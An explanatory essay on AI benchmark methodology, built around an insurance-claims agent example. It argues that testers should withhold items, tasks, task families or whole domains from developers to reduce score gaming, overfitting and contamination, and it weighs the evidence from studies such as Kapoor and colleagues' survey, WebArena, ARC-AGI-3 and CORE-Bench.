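# Withheld test domains as a guard against gaming benchmark scores

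## Benchmark scores, reliability and gaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), describes benchmarks as standardized tests and recalls two that affected the whole field. In 1987, poor results on a speech-to-text benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency helped bring on a long slump in AI funding. In 2012, a neural network's results on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, set off the boom in deep learning. Because results can have such large effects, a developer has reason to prepare for the test as well as to build a better system, and nobody can tell from the score alone which of the two happened. One guard against this is to withhold part of the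 test from the developer, anything from a single question to a whole field of work.

Suppose an insurance company wants to process claims with an agent, a language model that uses software tools to take actions such as looking up a policy, asking the customer a question or entering a payment. The company wants to know whether the agent will handle its claims correctly week after week, but it can only get a benchmark score.

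A domain is a field of work or subject matter. Insurance claims are this agent's deployment domain, the one in which the company will use it. A task family is a group of tasks within a domain that call for the same kind of solution. Hail damage to cars might be one family of claims and disputed hospital bills another. The benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) has this structure and simulates customer service in two domains, an airline and an online shop. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the airline tasks as bookings, cancellations, seat upgrades, loyalty-program queries and itinerary changes, any of which would make a task family. The agent being tested gets a set of policy rules and talks to a simulated customer. It succeeds only if the airline's or shop's database ends up in the expected state, with the right flight changed or the right return processed.

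A score also depends on the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of abstract puzzle environments whose workings a system has to discover for itself. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with a "Provider Adapter" harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral standard harness. An insurer that runs the model inside its own claims software is using yet another harness, so neither score strictly describes the insurer's system.

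### Why reliability is stricter than average success

A reliability score is a measured rate of success. It can be a simple average, but stricter measures require success on every repeated attempt. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability in the stricter sense, as reproducible success when the same agent repeats the same task, and treats the average success rate as a measure of capability.

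The usual measure comes from *τ-bench* and goes by the name pass^k ("pass hat k"). It is the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. An older measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. At *k* = 1 both equal the average success rate. As *k* grows, pass@k can only rise or stay level and pass^k can only fall or stay level. If a system attempts each task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates are

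$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \middle/ \binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k} \middle/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

If three of four attempts at a task succeed and *k* is 2, the attempts form six pairs. Both attempts succeed in three of those pairs, so pass^2 is one half. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. Pass@k makes sense for writing code, where automatic tests can discard failed attempts, but it makes little sense for insurance claims, because an insurer can't pay a customer four times and keep only the best payment.

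If the claims agent gets each claim right with probability 0.9, and its attempts are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. It would therefore fail at least once in more than half of all runs of eight.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the same power rule and adds that real runs often deviate from it, because attempts are not fully independent. Even when attempts are independent, applying the rule to the average success rate gives too low a figure if tasks differ in difficulty. For example, if the agent always settles the same nine claims in ten and always botches the tenth, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. For independent attempts, pass^8 is the average over tasks of *p*^8, where *p* is the success rate on a task. That average can't fall below the eighth power of the average *p* or exceed the average *p* itself, so a 90% average is compatible with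 any pass^8 between 43% and 90%. The insurer should care where in this range its agent lies, because it can send claims to human staff if the agent always fails on the same kind, but it can't tell which claims to send if they all carry the same one-in-ten risk.

Real agents fall between the extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the original *τ-bench* result for OpenAI's GPT-4o on the retail tasks, which was 61% on a single attempt and 25% on all eight (the paper labels the second figure "pass@8", but means success on every attempt). If every task had the same 61% chance of success, eight independent attempts would all succeed only about 2% of the time, so the model must have been reliable on some tasks and weak on others.

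Systems from 2026 still show large gaps of this kind. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results on 507 business-workflow tasks, each of which the models attempted 20 times. Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but only 17.60% every time. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 86.79% at least once and 22.00% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, with 58.31%, but second on the share of tasks completed all 20 times, with 46.89% against 47.53% for the leader, Claude Opus 5. At least three of the four models with a higher average than Astra therefore completed fewer tasks every time, so an insurer that chose by the average could easily pick a less dependable model.

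### Humanity's First Exam

Most well-known benchmarks test the upper limit of what models can do. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard expert questions, and GPT-4o answered 2.7% of them correctly when the exam came out in early 2025, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). In November 2026, Google DeepMind responded with a benchmark of questions that most people find easy. In a sample question from Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the task is to name the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

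In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe starting their benchmark with social-media posts that showed models making silly mistakes. They sorted a pilot set of 500 prompts into 23 single skills, then wrote new "seed" questions for each skill. Each seed had to test only one skill and make at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fail at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to find it simple, relatable and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. The finished benchmark has 544 text and image prompts across 20 skills, grouped in families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes each family as a seed and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout. These families are much narrower than a task family such as flight cancellations. The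 strictest measure, family pass^4, requires consistent success across repeated runs and across the related prompts.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models:

| Measure | Top five models |
| --- | --- |
| Single attempt (pass@1) | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success (family pass@4) | 100% |
| Consistent success (family pass^4) | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less there than on text. Faisal names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader at 92.4%, which matches the top of the range in the technical report, but misreads the measure in writing that the best model fails nearly 8% of the time. The 7.6% is a shortfall in consistent success over whole families, and the top models got only 2% to 4% of individual answers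 wrong.

Every seed was included because some model failed on it in May or June 2026, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. This selection also makes it harder to interpret Google's remark that frontier models made significant progress on the benchmark over the preceding six months. Newer models may do better on questions that earlier models failed, even if they fail just as often on other easy questions. The benchmark covers single questions without tools, which Kelly and colleagues chose so that the results would reflect the model and not a harness. A claims agent uses tools over many steps and can make a mistake at any of them.

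Google has published about a fifth of the prompts. Outside developers can study the style of the test but not most of its questions, which is already a mild form of withholding.

### Gaming, overfitting and contamination

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This can happen to benchmarks in several ways, and people often use the terms for them loosely.

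Gaming a benchmark means preparing for it in a way that raises the score without improving the ability the score is meant to measure. Suppose a public benchmark for insurance claims checks only the final decision, and the right decision in most of its difficult cases is a denial. A developer who notices this can raise the agent's score by tuning it to deny claims whenever it is unsure. The agent understands insurance no better, and customers with valid but complicated claims will suffer. If the developer instead uses the benchmark to discover that the agent misreads deductibles, and teaches it to read them correctly in any policy, that preparation is not gaming, because the higher score reflects a real improvement.

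Overfitting means fitting features of the known material that do not carry over to new material, and it can happen unintentionally. The standard example uses GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. *PAPER2LLM++* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment that gave 25 language models slightly altered versions of GSM8K problems. Models that had solved the originals often failed on the altered versions, with a gap of up to 20% in accuracy, while people did as well as before. Better prompting methods helped but did not close the gap. When the alteration added an arithmetic operation, most models lost more than 40%, though GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo did not. This larger drop is weaker evidence of overfitting than its size suggests, because an extra operation gives a model another chance to make a mistake. The models also belong to GPT-4's generation, so the experiment shows that overfitting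 occurs but does not measure how large the problem is today.

Contamination is a separate problem, in which a system gets information about the test's answers without using the ability under test. If the tester posts the claims tasks online with the correct settlements, a developer's web crawler may add the page to the training data. The model can then recall the settlement for a given claim without reading the policy, and the developer may not know that this happened.

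The categories overlap in practice. A developer who deliberately trains on leaked answers is gaming the test through contamination, and a model that has memorized the original GSM8K answers would fail on altered versions much as an overfitted model does. A private set of questions helps with some of these problems. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* gives training-data contamination and "benchmark hacking" as the reasons for the exam's private set, which its makers use from time to time to measure overfitting to the public questions. But the denial trick above would still work on secret questions if they also leaned toward denial, because the developer only needs to know what sort of test is coming.

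### Four ways to test a claims agent

The insurer hires an independent tester, who has to decide how much to tell the agent's developer. There are four arrangements:

- (a) The tester publishes the claims tasks. The developer can practice on the very tasks that will produce the score, and gaming, overfitting and contamination are all possible.
- (b) The tester announces that the domain is insurance claims but keeps the tasks secret. The developer can't memorize answers. It can still hire claims adjusters, write thousands of practice claims and fit the harness to insurance forms.
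- (c) The tester keeps the domain itself secret. The developer hears only that the test will involve some kind of office work, and the tester then gives the agent insurance claims.
- (d) The tester uses only other office work, such as invoices, payroll and travel bookings. The agent never sees a claim during the test.

Under arrangement (b), much of what a developer would do to prepare for secret claims tasks would also make the agent better at claims, which is what the insurer is paying for. Some preparation, though, would raise the score without improving the agent's work, and the score in (b) doesn't separate the two kinds of improvement.

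Arrangements (c) and (d) differ in what the tester observes, though in both the developer may never have practiced on claims. Arrangement (c) withholds the deployment domain from the developer but keeps it in the test. If the agent settles 45 of 50 claims correctly, the insurer has watched it do the job under conditions that gave the developer no particular reason to prepare for it, although those 50 claims may not resemble the insurer's own. In (d), the test doesn't include the deployment domain. An agent that handles 45 of 50 invoices and payroll runs correctly may be just as good at claims, but nobody has tested it on them, so the insurer needs a separate argument that success with invoices and payroll predicts success with claims.

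Bad results differ in the same way. An agent that fails 30 of 50 claims in (c) is a poor claims agent, at least with that harness, but an agent that fails 30 of 50 payroll runs in (d) might have failed because of tax tables, which no claim involves.

Keeping the test domains secret does not turn (d) into (c). If the tester hid from the developer that the test would consist of payroll and invoices, those would be withheld domains in the full sense, and a good score on them would be hard to game. But for the insurer, claims would still be an untested domain.

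## What can be withheld: items, tasks, task families and domains

A tester can withhold items, tasks, task families or whole domains, and the airline half of *τ-bench* has examples of each. An item is one concrete case with its own names, dates and amounts, such as a particular customer who wants to cancel a Friday flight to Denver. A task is a job with its own goal and complications, such as canceling a trip after the customer has flown the first leg, and it can have any number of items. That task belongs to the task family of cancellations, in the domain of airline customer service. Withholding one level also withholds everything below it, since a developer who doesn't know the domain can't know its cancellation tasks either.

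| Withheld | Example | Shortcut it blocks | Shortcut it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items | New customers and flights for known tasks | Stored answers | A fixed script for each task, with blanks for the name and flight |
| Tasks | Cancellations with unfamiliar complications | Scripts for particular tasks | A procedure that works only for cancellations |
| Task families | Seat upgrades, when the developer has seen only cancellations | Procedures for particular families | Prompts and tools fitted to airline policies and databases |
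| Domains | A hotel or a tax office | Fitting to airlines | Fitting to the format and scoring of the test |

Some shortcuts work even when the test domain is withheld, and they can raise scores substantially. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found one in *τ-bench*. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty answers therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. Keeping the airline domain secret would not have helped, because the empty agent used no knowledge of airlines.

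*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) withholds individual items but not task families. It publishes one case from each of 41 families of electrical-engineering problems and generates fresh cases from a private seed (a secret starting value for the random draw). Three agents, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, attempted the published case and one fresh case in every family. All three scored at least as high on the fresh cases as on the published ones, which is good evidence that they were not relying on stored answers, though the fresh cases may have been slightly easier. The comparison can't detect a procedure fitted to the 41 families, because such a procedure would work equally well on both sets.

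*BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, withholds material one level up, at the level of tasks. Its makers keep many tasks private and plan to use them to check whether models overfit to the published ones. But the private tasks cover the same banking workflows. A developer who built a harness for exactly those workflows would see no drop on the private tasks, and a bank with other workflows would learn little from the good result.

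### Matching the withheld set to the claim

Whether any of this is a defect depends on what people want to conclude from the score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, turned this into a principle: the more general an agent's intended use, the more the withheld set should differ from the material the developer knows. They distinguish four levels of generality. A distribution-specific benchmark covers one task under fixed conditions, such as US grade-school math problems. A task-specific benchmark also covers one task, such as booking a flight, but allows for changes in the conditions, such as a new layout on the booking site. A domain-general benchmark claims to measure any task in a domain, and a general-purpose benchmark claims to measure ability across domains. (Their "task" is a broad one. Booking flights is closer to a task family in the sense above.)

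For most of the history of machine learning, withheld samples from the same source were enough because a model did one job, such as filtering spam. But people give agents jobs that nobody listed in advance. Kapoor and colleagues argue that agents are also easier to overfit than plain language models, because agent benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks and a developer can write knowledge of those tasks directly into the agent's program. In principle, a lookup table could score 100% on many of these benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark makers responsible for preventing overfitting, since it's much easier to design one benchmark without shortcuts than to inspect every agent for them.

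Withheld tests have to stay within what the developer claims its system can do. If a company sells a tool for Python programmers and promises nothing else, a secret test in Java can't show whether it kept its promise.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the principle to 17 agent benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as having an appropriate withheld set if it had one at the right level or if its makers had said they intended to create one.

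| Level of generality | What the tester should withhold | Benchmarks with an appropriate withheld set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution-specific | Samples from the same source | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | Out-of-distribution samples | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed. One was WebShop, a simulated online store whose makers also tested their agent on real sites such as Amazon. The only domain-general benchmark to pass was Mind2Web, which withholds two whole categories of website. Several others had withheld sets too similar to the known material. AlfWorld, a benchmark of household chores, tests agents in unseen rooms but on the same six types of chore as in training. GAIA, one of the two general-purpose benchmarks, withholds 300 questions, but nothing indicates that they differ in kind from the published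 ones.

These numbers are less certain than they look. Many benchmark makers had not stated how general a claim they were making, so Kapoor and colleagues had to guess the level. The domain-general row also depends on how one treats plans to extend a benchmark. *τ-bench* and another benchmark, MINT, had announced plans to add new tasks, and *τ-bench* also planned new domains. Neither counted as a pass, presumably because the plans did not include withholding the additions. On a more generous reading, the row would be 3 of 8. The zero in the last row is based on only two benchmarks.

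The survey dates from July 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated its count by level since. A year later, Zhu and colleagues checked ten agent benchmarks for any measure against contamination, which is a weaker requirement. They gave credit to SWE-Lancer and BIRD for private test sets and to MLE-bench for experiments that measure contamination, but none to SWE-bench Verified, τ-bench, WebArena, OSWorld, Cybench or GAIA. The result for GAIA is odd because Kapoor and colleagues had found 300 withheld questions there, and it suggests that such counts depend a good deal on who does them.

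Another reason so few benchmarks withhold domains is that an agent can't attempt an unfamiliar benchmark until somebody writes software to connect the two, and a developer who writes it learns what the test looks like. *Ready For General Agents?*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes how benchmarks are built for incompatible kinds of agent. *τ-bench* is designed for agents that converse with a customer, and WebArena for agents that click and scroll. A secret domain therefore needs an interface that the developer already knows and that many domains share. According to the post, BrowserGym provides this for web browsers and Harbor for the command line, but no framework yet connects every agent to every environment.

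### A hand-written rule for Reddit

WebArena shows what can happen when a benchmark publishes everything. It has 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit, Wikipedia and an online shop. When Kapoor and colleagues examined it, the leading agent, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than twice the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up.

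STeP owed much of this to rules its developers had written by hand for the benchmark's tasks. Several of the Reddit tasks, for example, require the agent to open a user's profile. STeP adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's base address instead of looking for a link to the profile.

Withholding items would never expose this rule, because it works for any username. Withholding tasks wouldn't expose it either, as long as the new tasks are on the same copy of Reddit and profiles matter in them. A new discussion site would probably expose it at once, and so would a redesign of Reddit. If the new site keeps its profiles under "/members/", for example, the rule produces an address that doesn't exist. Kapoor and colleagues argue that STeP's accuracy would be drastically lower on unseen websites, since none of the hand-written rules would work there. They infer this from how the agent works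 and did not run it on new sites. An agent with a good language model might recover from some dead links. The 35.8% is also uncertain, because STeP's developers left out eight tasks and their logs count some failed tasks as successes.

Kapoor and colleagues add that small risks of failure compound when an agent calls such rules dozens of times in one task. If a task needs 30 different rules, and each has a 2% chance of having stopped working, the chance that all 30 still work is 0.98^30, or about 55%. This assumes that the rules fail independently, which isn't true of 30 calls to the same rule, since those succeed or fail together.

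STeP was designed to provide reusable procedures for tasks that are known in advance. A rule about page addresses is sensible for that purpose, and a company with one stable internal website might want exactly that, so it would be unfair to call STeP a cheat. But the leaderboard is misleading when people read it as a ranking of agents for the web in general, and WebArena encouraged that reading by presenting its benchmark as a realistic and varied test.

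To catch rules of this sort, Kapoor and colleagues want benchmarks to include the changes that real websites go through. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping a test environment frozen after its release. They cite OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use that relied on live websites. Later changes to those sites broke the scoring of 13 of the 46 problems in its section on the Chrome browser, which lowered a leading open-source agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Testers can follow both recommendations by making a second frozen copy of each site, with a different layout and different addresses, and keeping that copy secret.

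### Designs that withhold more than items

Research on image recognition has long used a procedure called leave-one-domain-out testing. Given *k* domains, researchers train a model on all but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this until every domain has had its turn. The score is the average

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{accuracy of } f_{-i} \text{ on } D_i,$$

where *f*₋ᵢ is the model trained without domain *D*ᵢ. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, which standardized the procedure for a group of image datasets. In one of them the same kinds of object appear as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They drew attention to a leak in the procedure. Researchers try many settings for a model, and if they pick the settings that do best on the left-out domain, that domain has helped to shape the model after all. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore wanted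 every method to come with a rule for choosing its settings. Once they had tuned all the methods with equal care, ordinary training did about as well as the techniques that researchers had invented for unfamiliar domains.

WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, uses a fixed split instead of rotating it. A model that detects tumors trains on tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. A model that identifies animals is tested on pictures from new camera traps. This literature calls each hospital a domain, but the task is the same in every hospital, so in the terms used above WILDS withholds items from a new source.

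Leave-one-domain-out testing works poorly for agents built on large language models. A developer can leave insurance, for example, out of an agent's prompts, tools and final tuning, but not out of the underlying model, whose training data includes web text about insurance. Retraining a large model once for each domain would also cost far too much. The procedure also relies on the developers' honesty, because it withholds the domain only from the model, and the developers know all the domains from the start.

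Babel, a speech program that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran in the 2010s, tested developers on a "surprise language" that was deliberately kept secret from them beforehand. The program aimed to search recorded speech for keywords in languages with little training data. The teams practiced on languages they knew about, which in the first round were Cantonese, Pashto, Tagalog and Turkish. The organizers then revealed the surprise language, Vietnamese in 2013, and gave the teams a limited set of recordings and a short, fixed time to build a system for it.

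Before the announcement, teams could hire Vietnamese linguists or tune a system to Vietnamese tones only if they happened to guess the language. Afterwards they could do both. Babel thus measured how well a team could build a system for a new language at short notice, rather than how well a finished system handles one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents. In zero-shot transfer, an agent trained in one environment is used in another without adaptation, while in few-shot adaptation it first gets a handful of demonstrations from the new environment. A customer should ask for the test that matches the contract. If the supplier will spend a month fitting the agent to the customer's business, a test that allows time for adaptation, as Babel's did, is more representative than a test of the unadapted agent.

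ARC-AGI-3 has no languages or subject matter to withhold, since its puzzles avoid words and outside knowledge. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 25 public environments, 55 semi-private ones for testing models that run on a company's own servers, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The two private sets together outnumber the public one by more than four to one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The Foundation deliberately made the private environments harder and gave them few mechanics in common with the public ones, which exist only to demonstrate the format.

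The Foundation changed the design because it believes that secrecy no longer protected the two earlier versions, whose private tasks closely resembled the public ones. A developer could use a model to generate similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, possibly millions of times, until the private tasks were mostly familiar. As evidence, the Foundation cites a run of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and its reasoning used the correct ARC color for each number, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colors. This makes it very likely that the model had seen a good deal of ARC data in training. It doesn't show that Google generated puzzles in bulk, and the Foundation leaves open whether the preparation was intentional.

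### Two forms of overfitting

The Foundation distinguishes two kinds of overfitting to ARC-AGI-3. Task-specific overfitting means building a system with knowledge of the public environments and testing it on them. To show how far this can go, the Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human players' moves. Domain-specific overfitting means building a system to play ARC-AGI-3 in general, for instance by training it on many similar synthetic environments or by writing strategies for such puzzles into its harness. The system then gets better at unseen ARC-AGI-3 environments but no better at anything else.

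ARC-AGI-3's private environments prevent task-specific overfitting. They are a weaker defense against domain-specific overfitting, even when they differ sharply from the public ones, because a developer knows that the test will consist of small turn-based puzzles on a colored grid and can prepare for many varieties of them. All 135 environments belong to this one known domain, so ARC-AGI-3 withholds task families but no domain, in the sense used here.

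The Foundation tries to close the gap by limiting its official leaderboard to general-purpose systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. Under the rules in the paper, every model gets the same short prompt, with no added tools and no handmade harness. The Foundation can enforce the rules on prompts and harnesses because it runs the tests. It has no comparable way to check what a company put into its training data, and the paper promises to discount targeted preparation only "to the extent possible".

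### Hard cases

It is often unclear which level new material belongs to. A second programming language could count as a new task or a new domain, and a new website may or may not count as a new domain. A workable approach is to list what the developer could have built from the known material and ask how much of it would still work on the new material.

ARC-AGI-3 uses a version of this test. Two environments count as too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs placed end to end. This threshold is lenient. If each environment needs a 100-line program, the pair fails only if 100 lines suffice for both, which means that the second environment requires no additional code. A pair that needs 120 lines together would pass, although most of the solution is shared. The test therefore removes only near-duplicates, and a tester who wants new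 task families would need a stricter threshold.

An agent that repairs bugs in Python projects might read the bug report, find the faulty file, edit it and run the tests. That procedure would also work in Java, but the commands for building the project and running its tests would not, nor would anything the developer had hard-coded about Python's error messages. Kapoor and colleagues accordingly list other languages among the out-of-distribution samples that SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, could withhold. On this view, Java is the same work under changed conditions, or at most a new task family. A language for describing computer chips would be a better candidate for a new domain, because the agent would have to deal with timing and circuits, and that work belongs to another profession.

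Part of the confusion about websites comes from the word "domain". WebArena uses it for a type of website, such as shops or forums, while Kapoor and colleagues treat everything on the web as one domain. If a domain is a field of work, both usages can mislead. A second online shop belongs to the same domain as the first, even though its pages look different, while a site for managing software projects belongs to another, even though the agent reaches it through the same browser. STeP's profile rule would probably fail on a second forum, so testing on another site of the same type is enough to catch brittle rules. But an agent tuned to fill shopping carts and find the checkout button would pass on a second shop, and only a site for another kind of work would show how narrow it is.

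*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends splitting test material by environment as well as by task, ideally with different websites, task types and difficulty levels in the withheld set. But if the withheld sites are also harder, a lower score on them could come from the difficulty, from overfitting or from both. ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem because its private environments are harder by design.

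Research fields are harder to classify than websites. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data, using tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, 2026) built an out-of-distribution version with 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. They ran twelve configurations of OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI on both versions. Scores ranged from 85% to 97% on the 39 tasks of the corrected main version and from 84% to 100% on the new one. The average fell from about 94% to 91%, a difference of less than one task in 19.

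This is weaker evidence of transfer to new domains than it appears. With so few tasks, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%. Four of the 19 tasks come from computer science and economics, which are not clearly new fields. Nadgir and colleagues also dropped five tasks after finding errors in them while examining the agents' failures. That was right if the tasks were faulty, but dropping tasks after checking only the failures can only raise scores.

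The larger difficulty is that the task in CORE-Bench is almost the same in physics as in medicine. In either field the agent installs software packages, gets somebody else's code to run and reads off a number. Software and file layouts vary between fields, as Nadgir and colleagues point out, so the new version does test whether agents can handle those differences. But nearly everything a developer might have built for the medical papers would also be useful for the physics papers. The result is evidence that these agents can reproduce computations in fields outside the original benchmark, but much weaker evidence that they can do other work in physics, such as designing an experiment.

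## The argument from a withheld domain to reliability in use

Suppose the tester gives the claims agent a secret test in payroll and the agent does well. To conclude that the agent will also do well on claims, the insurer has to accept five premises:

1. Developers raise scores by preparing for what they know about a test.
2. They can't prepare specifically for a domain they can't identify.
3. The score on a withheld domain therefore reflects only preparation they would have made anyway.
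4. The withheld domain and the deployment domain are exchangeable, meaning that one could swap them without changing what one would predict about the agent.
5. The conditions of the test match the conditions of use.

If all five premises are true, the score predicts reliability in use. The first three establish at most that the payroll score is not inflated by gaming, so the argument also needs the last two. Exchangeability is much easier to accept if the tester happens to withhold insurance claims, because the result then only has to generalize from one set of claims to another.

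### Preparing for a known test

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat benchmarking as a game. The benchmark's designer first chooses the rules of evaluation, and the developers then decide simultaneously how much to spend on improvements that help only with that benchmark. They prove that under the usual rules this game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers spend, at least one of them could do better by spending more or less. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) likewise describes developers who adapt their investments to the evaluation they face. Both works assume that developers respond to such incentives, so neither is evidence that they do.

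Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) provide better evidence in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, without using the test questions themselves. A developer might add practice questions in the style of the benchmark, or choose the mixture of training data that gives the best benchmark scores. They tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training as chatbots. Models from after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

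To test whether the newer models were simply better, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data before testing them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar data. They also fine-tuned copies of older models, which then scored about 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. These gains were similar to the newer models' original lead.

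Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU was skill at taking multiple-choice tests. A tester can also score a question without listing the options, by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are normally scored this way. The newer models had no significant lead on either. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both as multiple-choice tests, the newer models led by about 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Without listed options, their lead on MMLU shrank to less than one point.

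All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiments can't show whether a developer was aiming at a benchmark or just following common practice. The argument doesn't depend on intent, only on whether preparing for known features of a test can raise scores substantially. The experiments support that well.

### Guessable domains

The multiple-choice result also counts against the second premise. A developer who had never heard of ARC or HellaSwag could have raised its scores on the rewritten versions by practicing multiple-choice questions on any subject. Hiding the domain doesn't prevent this. Testers can vary the format to reduce the advantage, or choose a format that the agent will also encounter in use, so that practice with it helps the customer.

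Developers can also guess the domain, because companies will pay an agent to do only a limited number of kinds of office work that a tester can score. Customer service, bookkeeping, payroll, insurance, legal research and software repair are obvious candidates. Public documents may narrow the list further, and a developer with enough money could prepare for every domain on it.

Whether that would be gaming depends on what the developer builds. Hiring payroll clerks, claims adjusters and paralegals to teach the model their work is real improvement. Preparing a separate scoring trick for each field would be gaming, but keeping the domain secret makes each trick much less useful. Suppose the developer has narrowed the withheld domain down to twenty equally likely candidates. A trick that adds ten points in one domain adds only half a point to the expected score, so the developer would need twenty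 such tricks to be sure of the ten points. An improvement in reading long documents would help in most of the twenty domains.

Even if a developer really prepares the agent for all twenty domains, the score is weaker evidence of its reliability in other domains. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time in the domains its developer thought of and 60% of the time elsewhere. A tester who draws from the same list of obvious domains will report about 90%. That figure is roughly right for an insurer, because insurance is an obvious domain, but far too high for a seed bank or a harbor authority. The second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form: developers can't prepare more for the test domain than for the other domains they consider likely.

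### Preparation that nobody aimed at the test

Even when nobody games the test, developers will have prepared for different domains. One may have trained its model on thousands of payroll problems because it has a large accounting firm among its customers. Another may have worked mostly with hospitals. If the secret domain is payroll, the first developer's agent will probably win, although the second might be better at insurance claims. The comparison misleads the insurer even though both scores reflect only preparation that the developers would have made anyway, as the third premise requires.

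Secrecy also makes accidental overlap between training and test data harder to discover. A developer can check training data against a published benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of all 1,535 tasks in a training set with 3,251 test problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact matches, near-duplicates and similarity of meaning. With a withheld domain, the developer doesn't have the test and the tester usually doesn't have the training data, so neither can make this comparison alone. Even a complete comparison would find only copied or closely paraphrased problems, and it wouldn't remove the advantage of having practiced similar ones.

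*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes how psychologists who study animals interpret a test in light of the animal's evolutionary history, previous training and familiarity with the apparatus. Artificial agents that learned from different training material are similarly hard to compare, because a difference in their scores could come from the learning method or from the material. Researchers then have to compare each combination of method and material as a whole.

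This may not matter to a customer, who is buying the whole system. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish model evaluation, in which researchers want to know which changes to a model's design or training data improve it, from downstream evaluation, in which somebody is choosing a system to use. Accidental practice in payroll confounds the researchers' comparison, but it helps a company that needs payroll done. The insurer is in a more awkward position because, although it too is choosing a product, the accidental practice raises the score in a domain it doesn't care about.

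### Equal preparation before testing

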